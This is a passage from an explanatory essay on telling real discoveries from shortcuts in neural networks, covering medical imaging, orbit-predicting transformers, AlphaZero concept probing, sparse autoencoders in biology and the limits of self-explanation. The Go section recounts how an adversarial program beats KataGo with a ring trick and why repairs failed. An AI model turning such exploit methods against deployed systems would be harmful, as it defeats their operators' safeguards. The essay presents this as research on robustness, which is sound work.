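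Thompson's Belle relied almost entirely on search and would have played weakly without it. If a program still beats masters without any search, its network must judge positions better than they do, so it makes sense to look in the network for concepts that people lack. If it loses to them, the network may still contain such concepts, since a player can be weaker overall and yet understand one kind of position better. Masters look ahead too, so a program without search is best compared with masters who have only a few seconds for each move.

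The strength that remains is still partly the product of search, because AlphaZero's network learned from games in which the program did search. The network therefore stores the results of an enormous amount of earlier computation. Thompson's table is an extreme case, since it does no search during play and would keep its full strength in this test, although it contains no concepts. The experimenter should therefore choose positions unlike those in the training games, because a concept should still help there and stored answers are of no use.

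## When a system has found a new signal, is it a discovery or a shortcut?

Some neural networks get answers from medical images that no doctor can get from them. Comparing such a network with experts can show that it picks up something they miss, but not what that is. It may be a fact about the body that medicine has overlooked, or a shortcut, such as a trace of how the images were collected. Four well-known cases date from 2017 to 2021. Three looked like discoveries, and one was a failure. The networks are old, but researchers still use the same tests.

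### Knees, eyes and chest X-rays

Radiologists use the Kellgren-Lawrence scale to grade knee arthritis on X-rays. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade, which led some researchers to suspect causes outside the knee, such as stress. To test this, a team from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley trained a network to predict from the X-ray alone how much pain the patient reported in that knee. The team trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients, tested it on 1,295 other patients, and published the work in 2021.

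On the team's pain scale, Black patients were on average 10.6 points worse off than the others. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9 percent of the original gap. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43 percent. The team concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from knee damage that the grading scale misses. The scale's developers had worked decades earlier with white British patients. The team could not find out which features of the X-ray the network used.

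The second case concerns the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a network on retinal photographs, about 1.8 million by a later count. The network distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eye doctors do no better than chance at this task, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), which repeated the result in patients with diabetic eye disease using far fewer photographs.

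Nobody has identified what the network responds to. One candidate is retinal thickness, since *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) finds that women have thinner retinas than men even after adjusting for the length of the eye. But *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) describes the features behind the prediction as elusive.

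Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained networks to predict from a chest X-ray whether patients described themselves as Black, white or Asian. Radiologists can't do this. In three large American collections, the networks identified Black patients with AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99. The researchers then trained a probe on the internal representations of a network that had been trained only to find disease, and the probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. A diagnostic program may therefore pick up a patient's race without anyone intending it. If that led the program to misdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same X-ray would have no way to notice.

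### Networks that recognized the source of the image

In 2020 many groups built networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical network with the same kind of data. The 408 images of infected patients came from a public collection that volunteers had gathered from scientific articles and websites, while the 112,120 images of uninfected patients came from a single American hospital, so any difference between the two collections predicted the disease.

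The network did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half its performance on images from Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same region, and these did just as badly on the original images. They later audited hundreds of variants, and Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that better data made a large difference and the network's design made little.

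### Tests that separate the two

A shortcut that depends on one hospital's equipment or habits should fail at another hospital. The COVID-19 networks did fail. But when Banerjee and colleagues tested each of the networks that predicted race on the other two collections, the networks kept an AUC of at least 0.96 for Black patients.

A system's performance can drop at a new hospital even if it hasn't learned a shortcut, and DeGrave and colleagues tested one such explanation. Journals tend to print clear examples, so the infected patients in the first collection may have been easier to recognize. But the drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as infected only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

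A network can also pass this test while using a shortcut, if the shortcut exists at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about equally well in both collections. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) examined the same American hospital's images and found that the odds of a label for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) were more than three times as high when the beam had passed from front to back, probably partly because different patients get the two kinds of image. A network that used beam direction would look competent wherever hospitals choose the direction in the same way.

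Investigators can also remove or alter parts of the image. Technicians mark the side of the body on an X-ray with a letter, and the style of the letter differed between the infected and uninfected collections. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. This multiplied the network's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 by about a million. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect. The network had learned to rely heavily on the letter, though it also used the lungs.

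For race, the same method ruled out many possible sources of the signal but did not find the actual one. Banerjee and colleagues divided the X-ray into nine squares and blacked out one at a time. The AUC for telling white patients from the rest stayed at 0.90 or 0.91, so a letter in one corner could not be responsible. Most squares were nearly sufficient on their own. The network also still did well when the researchers filtered out everything except fine texture, leaving images that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. In heart scans the signal is easier to locate. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) reports that networks predicted race accurately from images with the heart removed, and less accurately from images cropped tightly around the heart. Most of the signal therefore lay outside the heart, in places such as the fat under the skin.

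By 2026 researchers could also add things to an image. *RoentMod* describes an image generator that adds a single disease to a healthy chest X-ray. When its developers ran existing diagnostic programs on the edited X-rays, the programs often raised their estimates for other diseases too. Since the rest of the X-ray was meant to stay the same, this suggests that the programs treat one disease as a cue for another.

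Researchers often use heat maps, which color the regions that most influence the output, instead of such experiments. Heat maps can suggest what to alter, which is how DeGrave and colleagues used them. They are poor evidence on their own, because a map can show that a network responds to the area around a blood vessel without showing what about that area matters.

The third test is to control for known causes. Banerjee and colleagues examined whether X-rays might reveal race through body weight or through diseases that are more common in one group. They got an AUC of only 0.55 when they predicted race from body mass index alone, and at most 0.61 from the recorded diseases. Among patients with no recorded disease, the network still reached 0.94 for Black patients. They concede that ruling out causes one at a time leaves open the possibility that many slight differences together reveal race.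 *Bias in vital signs?* (2025) makes this more plausible. It reports an AUC of 0.74 for distinguishing Black from white patients using vital signs alone, and 0.78 after matching the patients exactly by age.

The last test requires more thought. Investigators spell out a rival to the explanation they favor, work out what it implies, and look for a case where the two predict different results. They learn little from a result that both predict, however impressive it is.

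*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of work published up to 2024, found that most machine-learning studies of medical images neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

### The tests applied to the knee

These tests are especially important for the knee study, because the same collection of X-rays has since produced absurd results. Healthcare in Europe reports that Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on it that could "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and even the year the X-ray was taken. The accuracy was moderate, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) notes that these predictions also came with heat maps. Diet probably varies with things an X-ray does reveal, such as the clinic that took it, and pain could vary with them too.

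1. Another hospital. The 1,295 test patients were new to the network, but they belonged to the same research project as the others. The team found no sign that the network had learned something peculiar to one recruitment site, and they called for a test on an independent population. Until someone carries it out, a quirk that all the project's sites share remains possible.

2. Removing parts of the image. The team found no evidence that the network used image artifacts, and they published a heat map. The refried beans show how little a heat map proves. A stronger test would follow the heart study: erase the joint, train the network again, and see whether it still predicts pain. If it does, the signal is not in the joint.

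3. Known causes. The obvious rival is that the network recognizes Black patients and predicts more pain for them, which is a live possibility now that networks are known to detect race in X-rays. But its score still predicted pain when the team held race, income and education constant, and it did so better than the radiologists' grade within each group. Recognizing race can't help to rank patients of the same race. The grade and other standard measurements together explained 73 percent of the variation in the network's score, so most of what it measures is familiar, and the rest is either new or noise.

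4. A prediction on which the explanations disagree. The team trained another network without any Black patients, so it had no opportunity to learn that they report more pain. If recognizing race were the whole story, this network should have explained no more of the gap than the radiologists' grade did. It explained 2.3 times as much. Networks trained on equally many patients of all groups explained 4.9 times as much on average. That difference doesn't help to decide the matter, because both explanations predict it: a network without Black patients can learn neither their race nor any kind of damage that mainly affects them.

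The patient's other knee is an even better comparison, because race, diet, clinic and year are the same for both knees but the pain often differs. A network that reliably picks out the more painful knee must be using something about the knee.

On this evidence, the network has probably found real damage that the scale misses. The improvement is modest: the network's score explains 16 percent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the scale's grade. Doctors can't yet look for this damage themselves because nobody has described it.

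### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Even a signal that passes every test may not rest on the principle a person would infer from it. Astronomy is a good test case because the principle is known. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the two masses and weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applied to many things other than orbits.

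Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation. To test whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already worked with forces should need few examples, but this one did badly on our own solar system after seeing 1 percent of the true forces.

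They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. It found five different formulas in five different samples of solar systems, all of them nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. As a control, they gave a second model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search found Newton's law in every sample.

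The network had evidently learned something, and in *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated what it might be. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 steps and represented each step with an unrelated symbol, so the network first had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and varied how many past positions the network was given. When it was given 100, probes could read the dimensions of Kepler's ellipse from its internal representations almost perfectly, and Newton's force less well. When it was given only two, probes could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

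The Keplerian network made the more accurate predictions, because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to small errors than a force calculated from two. Anyone who chose between the networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one without the deeper law. The choice would matter if conditions changed, for example if a passing star pulled a planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect only Newtonian networks to work in situations unlike those they were trained on, though they present this as speculation.

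### The ring that Go programs overlook

Go programs show what can happen when a system meets such a situation. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available program trained much like AlphaZero, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it, with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. This attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the attacker still won 72 percent.

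Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the ring. The trick also works against other leading programs, and human experts have learned to win with it without a computer's help. KataGo had learned to judge groups by playing against itself, and those games seldom tested it on rings. People who watched it defeat professionals would have assumed that it could tell when a large group was about to die, since beginners learn to see this.

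Attempts to repair the weakness have not gone well. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three. KataGo's developer had added positions with rings to its training games, and the program stopped losing to the original attacker. After the researchers trained the attacker further, it used a larger ring to win 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Next, they put a program through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns learning from each other. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, beat the resulting program in 81 percent of games, although it won less often when the defender searched more. Finally, they built a program on a different type of network, and it also lost to the ring.

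All these rings pose the same problem to a human player. The programs seem to have learned to deal with particular rings, so each variation was partly new to them. An operator's correction may likewise fix only the cases she has shown the system, even when the system appears to have learned the general principle.

### When an unexplained signal is useful anyway

A signal can be useful long before anyone knows its cause. Vafa and colleagues themselves mention that astronomers predicted orbits before Newton, and that breeders could predict the traits of an animal's offspring before Gregor Mendel's work on heredity. It would have been foolish to ignore those predictions until someone could explain why they worked.

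This is a good reply when the user needs only a prediction and the signal has held up under the changes expected in use. A possible example is preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. *Retinal Vasculature as a Non-Invasive Window for Preeclampsia Prediction and Assessment* (2026) describes a study of 1,138 women in Shanghai, in which a network scored photographs of their retinas taken before the twentieth week. The score and the known risk factors together predicted preeclampsia with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the risk factors alone. A doctor could watch the high-scoring women more closely without knowing which features of the photographs produced the score. But the researchers reported no test on any other group of women, so the signal hasn't yet been shown to hold up under those changes.

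The reply is much weaker for the knee. A doctor can find out whether a patient is in pain by asking. The score matters because it suggests where the pain comes from, and therefore whom to operate on. The team calculated that if surgeons used the score in place of the radiologists' grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a replacement would rise from 11 to 22 percent. A new joint relieves the pain only if the old joint was causing it, so the surgeon needs to know the cause.

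A stable signal is also not much help when somebody gains by defeating it. KataGo judged groups reliably for years against opponents who were trying to play well, but other opponents could exploit its misjudgment of ring-shaped groups. A bank's fraud detector faces people who profit from finding a similar weakness, and its record with honest customers is little evidence of how it will do against them.

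## What can be learned by examining the system's internal representations?

Tests that compare a system's outputs or change its inputs did not identify the signal in the knee X-rays. Researchers can also look for such a signal inside the network. They have done this most thoroughly with AlphaZero, because chess players have named hundreds of concepts that researchers can compare with the network's internal representations.

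### Looking for human concepts

The main part of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and each turns a chess position into 16,384 numbers. The network uses the last layer's numbers to compute a probability for every possible move and an estimate of the game's result. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether the numbers these layers produce are related to human ideas about chess. They took many of the concepts they looked for from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose programmers had written rules for scoring features such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They added 116 of their own, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king.

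For each concept, they computed its value c in 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the numbers z that one layer produced for the same positions. They then fitted a linear probe, g(z) = w·z + b, which is a weighted sum of these numbers. They chose the weights to minimize

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

The first term is the probe's squared error. The second is a penalty, where ‖w‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the weights and λ sets how much that sum counts. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a few of the 16,384 numbers. McGrath and colleagues kept the probe simple because a more powerful one could compute the concept itself, and its success would then reveal nothing about AlphaZero.

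The researchers scored most probes on 30,000 new positions using r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. They also fitted probes directly to the board position and to a network with random weights. If those probes fail and the one on the trained network succeeds, the trained network must have learned to compute something closely related to the concept.

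They repeated this for every layer and at many points in a training run of a million steps. For roughly the first 32,000 steps the probes detected very little, and then many concepts became detectable within a short time. From step 64,000 on, a probe at the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, independently compared games between snapshots of the program taken during training. He judged that the snapshot from step 16,000 valued the pieces only crudely, that the one from step 32,000 valued them well, and that later snapshots improved mainly in king safety. When McGrath and colleagues measured which concepts best predicted the network's own evaluation, they found the same order.

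AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it cannot have picked up these concepts by imitation. But some of what it learned varied by chance between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, players regard two of Black's replies on the third move as equally good. In two of four training runs, AlphaZero gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent, and in the other two it gave the other reply more than 85 percent. So a researcher who finds something odd in one trained network should check whether it also appears in a second.

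McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of them the prediction was too favorable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore such captures because its search follows an exchange of pieces to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network apparently has to look ahead a little by itself.

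But a probe can only find a concept that somebody has already defined. Training one requires the value of c in thousands of positions, and nobody can supply those values for a concept that no person has. McGrath and colleagues had reason to think their list of concepts was incomplete. Most concepts on it became no more readable after about the tenth layer, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing things that were not on the list. The researchers also broke down the network's numbers into recurring patterns without using labels, and they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

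### A search without labels

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choice of moves in place of human labels. They took two versions of the program, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, which means it would score about 60 percent in a match between them. They then searched AlphaZero's games for positions where the two versions chose different moves. The stronger version's choice in these positions must come from something it learned late in training, so the idea behind it is less likely to be simple and familiar.

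In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line it chose with lines it had considered and rated lower, and they ignored pairs with nearly equal ratings, since the choice between those may be arbitrary. They assumed that AlphaZero chose its line because the line brings about more of some concept, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's numbers. Finding the concept then means finding a vector v, with one weight for each number in the layer, that solves this problem:

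minimize ‖v‖₁

such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every step t and every branching point j

Here z⁺ₜ is the layer's list of numbers after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the list after t moves of an inferior line that branched off at move j. The product v·z measures how much of the concept a position contains. The conditions require the chosen line to contain at least as much of the concept as the inferior lines at every step. Minimizing ‖v‖₁ keeps v sparse, as in the probes. For concepts that a plan is meant to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

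Suppose a layer had only three numbers. After one move they are (3, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 1, 3) in the inferior one, and after two moves they are (1, 6, 7) and (4, 2, 2). The middle number is higher by 4 in the chosen line both times, while the other two numbers are higher once and lower once. The best vector therefore puts all its weight on the middle number. (A vector of zeros would also meet the conditions as written, so a working version has to demand that the chosen line score higher by some margin.)

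The real layers are much larger, which makes such vectors easy to find. A plan followed for 20 moves gives about 300 conditions, and with 16,384 weights to adjust, some vector will almost always satisfy them, whether or not the plan had an idea behind it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their candidates represent known concepts or apply to a single position. The result therefore depends on how they filtered the candidates.

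Their first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. For each candidate vector, they collected other positions in which it separates AlphaZero's chosen line from an inferior one. The student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero, the latest one that picked AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Since any lesson from a stronger player may help, they trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. In the examples they show, the first student improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, it reached a level that AlphaZero needs between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of playing against itself to reach.

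This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to how they selected the student, so it is not an estimate of how many of AlphaZero's concepts are useless. A cutoff other than 20 percent could have given a different figure.

The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. For each collection they computed a set of basic directions, ordered by importance, from which the network's numbers for those positions can be rebuilt. They then checked which set is better for rebuilding the concept vector:

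novelty(v) = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The hᵢ are the first k directions from the human games, and the aᵢ are the first k from AlphaZero's games. The coefficients β and γ are chosen to fit v as closely as possible, so each term measures the part of v that the directions cannot reproduce. The score is positive if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduce v better than those from the human games. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the candidates that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, 17 or 18 passed both filters.

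One surviving vector picks out positions in which White gives up something that players are taught to value. In one such position, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose.

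Nobody has a name for this concept. Schut and colleagues describe it but warn that their description may not capture the whole idea. They also drew a graph of how the vector relates to named concepts such as space. Other methods produce words from the start, so they can find only what the available words can express. Some researchers train decoders that turn representations into text. Other methods propose differences between two groups of examples in ordinary language and then score them, and *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) likens its approach to these.

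### Whether the concepts are new

Schut and colleagues used a measurement called rank to choose which layers to search for new concepts. The rank of a set of positions is the number of independent directions in the network's internal representations of them. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, about 5 percent lower. At layer 23, which leads directly to the choice of move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. They treat rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and infer that AlphaZero's games may contain some that human games do not.

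The difference could also mean that AlphaZero's games are more varied. Schut and colleagues checked for this by computing the rank of the raw input, and found it slightly lower for AlphaZero's games (728 against 730). This check is weak because the later layers respond to combinations of pieces. The input records which piece stands on which square, so its rank hardly changes when pieces on familiar squares form new combinations.

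Training could also explain why AlphaZero's games had a higher rank than the grandmasters' games. The network learned from its own games, so it would be expected to represent the kinds of positions that occur in them in more detail than other kinds. A weak program might show the same pattern. This could be tested by repeating the experiment with the network from early in training and the bad games it played then. If those games also had a higher rank than the grandmasters' games, a higher rank would not be a sign of superior knowledge.

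The novelty score has a similar problem, because it compares concepts with a sample of human games, which doesn't contain everything humans know. Grandmasters know ideas that their opponents never allow them to carry out, and others they have analyzed at home and rejected as too risky. The score is also relative, so a vector can pass even if human games reproduce it quite well, as long as AlphaZero's games reproduce it somewhat better.

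The filter can also make the opposite mistake and discard a concept that no human involved was aware of. This can happen because the human games were run through AlphaZero's network, which may detect an opportunity that both players missed. The concept behind that opportunity would then count as present in human games.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is hard to define. Any complex concept will resemble known ones, they point out, and describing it in words makes the resemblance look closer, since words stand for existing ideas. They write that the elements of the bishop concept are known individually but the combination is new. This is a weaker claim than saying that AlphaZero has knowledge beyond the human range, and the evidence supports it better. The best evidence comes from outside the network. Strong players missed the moves, called some of them "not natural," and found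 more of AlphaZero's moves in new positions after studying examples.

It is also unclear whether these concepts apply outside standard chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues used only the standard game. It examines another network, which plays standard chess at 2750 Elo, about the level of the world's best grandmasters, but falls close to amateur level in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Much of what that network has learned must depend on the usual arrangement. Testing AlphaZero's concepts in Chess960 would show whether they depend on it too.

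### Whether the network uses them

Even if a concept is new and real, AlphaZero may not use it to choose moves. In the longer 2021 preprint of the AlphaZero probing work, McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the concept. A probe for an exposed king, for instance, might succeed by detecting how many pawns have left the king's side of the board. Testing the probe on new positions would not reveal the mistake if the two are also correlated there.

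The teaching test does not settle this either. The student receives only positions selected using the vector, along with AlphaZero's preferred moves. Its progress shows that those positions have something learnable in common, but AlphaZero might be finding the moves without using the vector.

To find out whether the system uses a concept, researchers have to intervene by changing the concept and seeing whether the output changes. The obvious way to do this in chess is to change the position on the board, but changing one concept this way can also change others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is under attack and shields its own king. Moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so this changes two concepts at once.

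The alternative is to leave the board alone and change the network's numbers. In the simplest version, the experimenter replaces z at one layer with

z′ = z + αv

and lets the later layers continue from there. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. If the network uses the concept, strengthening it should make the moves that fit it more probable, and weakening it should make them less so. Random vectors of the same length should not have this effect, and moves in positions where the concept is irrelevant should stay much the same. The size of α matters, because a large change can push the network into a state that no real position produces, and its output then means little.

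In their preprint, Schut and colleagues describe a test in which they amplified concept vectors inside the network. They ran it on strategic themes that players already know, not on the new concepts they had found in AlphaZero. The test supports the method for the known themes, but whether AlphaZero relies on the new concepts is still open. This matters little to a chess player who only wants good ideas, but an operator who asks why the system made a certain move needs to know.

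Interventions have given clearer answers about other chess networks. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) recounts work by Adam Karvonen on a language model trained only on lists of moves. Karvonen found that the model represents the board internally and uses that representation in its computations. Other researchers found that Leela, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, has learned to look ahead inside its network. Yet according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), preferences that Leela acquired in training can override what it computes by looking ahead. An operator who found the look-ahead and assumed that it explained the move would therefore sometimes be wrong.

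### Looking for new science in biological and medical models

In biology and medicine, researchers hope to find facts about the world inside the network. Most of them use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's internal numbers. Each of those numbers usually plays a part in several concepts, so it means little alone. The autoencoder rewrites the list z as a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds z from f. A common version is trained to minimize

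‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where ẑ is the rebuilt list. Each entry of f is called a feature. Nobody has to label anything in advance. The researchers look at the inputs on which a feature is active and try to work out what they have in common.

Examining internal representations works well for recovering what biologists already know. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. *SAE-RNA* (2025) cites work in which features of such a model matched functional motifs and local folds within proteins. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a model with more than 16,000 features, all annotated by agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5. The agents assigned 2,984 features to sites where other molecules bind and 1,189 to speeding up chemical reactions.

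Biologists established these structures without the models, so the matches are good evidence that the features can reflect real biology, but they are not discoveries. Labeling features with a language model may even hide discoveries, because a feature that corresponds to nothing known is likely to get the nearest familiar description. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines a model that predicts protein structure, offers a partial remedy by turning each proposed label into a prediction that could prove false. The paper also notes that sparse autoencoders tend to do worse than probes trained on labels, and that their appeal lies in finding concepts nobody has labeled.

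The best-documented candidate for a discovery concerns Alzheimer's disease. Blood contains short pieces of DNA released by dying cells. The company Prima Mente trained a model, Pleiades, on such pieces and on other human DNA, including methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. It then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from blood, using samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describes how it investigated what the classifier relied on.

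Goodfire's researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. Probes showed that Pleiades represents both the methylation and the length of each piece of DNA, but they did not show which of these the classifier uses. So the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated closely with the length of the pieces.

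They then tested the idea without the network. They computed 2,478 simple measurements of length, kept the 11 that were most consistently useful among the 81 people, and put them into a linear formula. On 25 people from another group, the formula distinguished patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.78. Formulas based on methylation or on the types of cell the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54, barely above chance. A formula combining all three kinds of measurement scored 0.84. The final formula did not detect Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to respond to brain disease in general.

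This is a test outside the model, but it included only 25 people. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length, which had an AUC of 0.78, and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. The intervals overlap widely, so the data do not firmly establish that length is the better marker. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks). The longer account more cautiously presents the work as a proof of concept, and says that fragment length may reflect the disease or may only be associated with something else that differed between patients and healthy people, such as how their samples were collected.

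Cancer researchers already use fragment length, and any laboratory that sequences the DNA can measure it, but its connection with Alzheimer's may be new. That connection is much easier to check than AlphaZero's concepts, since other researchers can collect blood in the same way from patients and healthy people and compare the lengths without running Pleiades. Showing why the disease would change the lengths will take laboratory experiments, which Goodfire has not done.

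Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, studied larger groups of patients. Their system applies sparse autoencoders to models trained on clinical data, translates the resulting features into medical terms, and tests whether they predict later disease. It recovered established warning signs for cancer and for liver, kidney and heart disease, and most of the associations it found also appeared in other patients at three sites. Sick people tend to have many abnormal results at once, so Holland and colleagues also adjusted for other concepts. This weakened the associations known to reflect general illness and left several that seemed specific to one disease.

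The associations that reappeared at other sites predict the disease, but they do not show that changing what was measured would prevent it. *FINGERS-7B*, a model of genetic, metabolic and clinical data, is meant to get closer to causes. *FINGERS-7B* reports patterns in gut bacteria that predict cognitive decline three to five years before symptoms, with an AUC of 0.89. To show that the bacteria contribute to the decline, researchers would have to change them in some people and follow what happens.

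Attempts with other models have gone less well. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reviews this work and calls the record mixed: protein models have yielded recognizable biological concepts, while models of gene activity in single cells offer "a more cautionary tale." It attributes this to a basic limitation of these methods, which interpret the model and not the world. For example, a perfect account of the internal workings of the network that predicted planetary orbits without Newton's law would have described curve fitting and taught astronomers nothing about gravity.

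## Can the system itself say why it does what it does?

Asking a system for its reasons is much easier than searching its internal representations, and it is what an operator would do with a human colleague. But people are less reliable at explaining their own choices than they seem. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory of why someone would make it, and mistake the theory for an observation of their own thinking.

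Human experts can also struggle to explain how they do what they do. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built programs called expert systems by interviewing experts and turning their rules into code. Michie reports that the experts were confident they could state their rules, but that very few of these systems ever earned money. His laboratory in Edinburgh tested experts on increasingly complex skills and found that they soon reached a point where they could not put the skill into words. Experts also listed measurements as relevant that later turned out to be redundant. When they train apprentices, they teach mostly through a carefully graded series of examples rather than rules.

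### Programs that state more than the experts could

Michie's solution was to have a program find the rules from the examples. If people can read those rules, they have a written account of something the expert knew how to do but could not explain. Michie called this "superarticulacy" in a 1986 lecture, *The Superarticulacy Phenomenon in the Context of Software Manufacture*. The soybean rules that Jacobsen adopted as his own reference are a good example. Another is WILLARD, which forecasts severe thunderstorms in the central United States. Its developers produced the rules from about 140 examples, and in several test cases its forecasts compared favorably with those of the national storm forecasting center.

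WILLARD can explain any forecast by displaying the rules that produced it, so the explanation is faithful. Whether people can follow it depends on how the system is designed. Quinlan's chess tree, for example, was unreadable. Michie's remedy was to split a large problem into smaller ones with a short rule for each. WILLARD has 30 such rules in a hierarchy about four levels deep.

A language model has no such rules to show. When someone asks it to explain an answer, it generates the explanation the way it generates any other text, and nothing in its design guarantees that the explanation matches the computation that produced the answer.

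### Carrying the one

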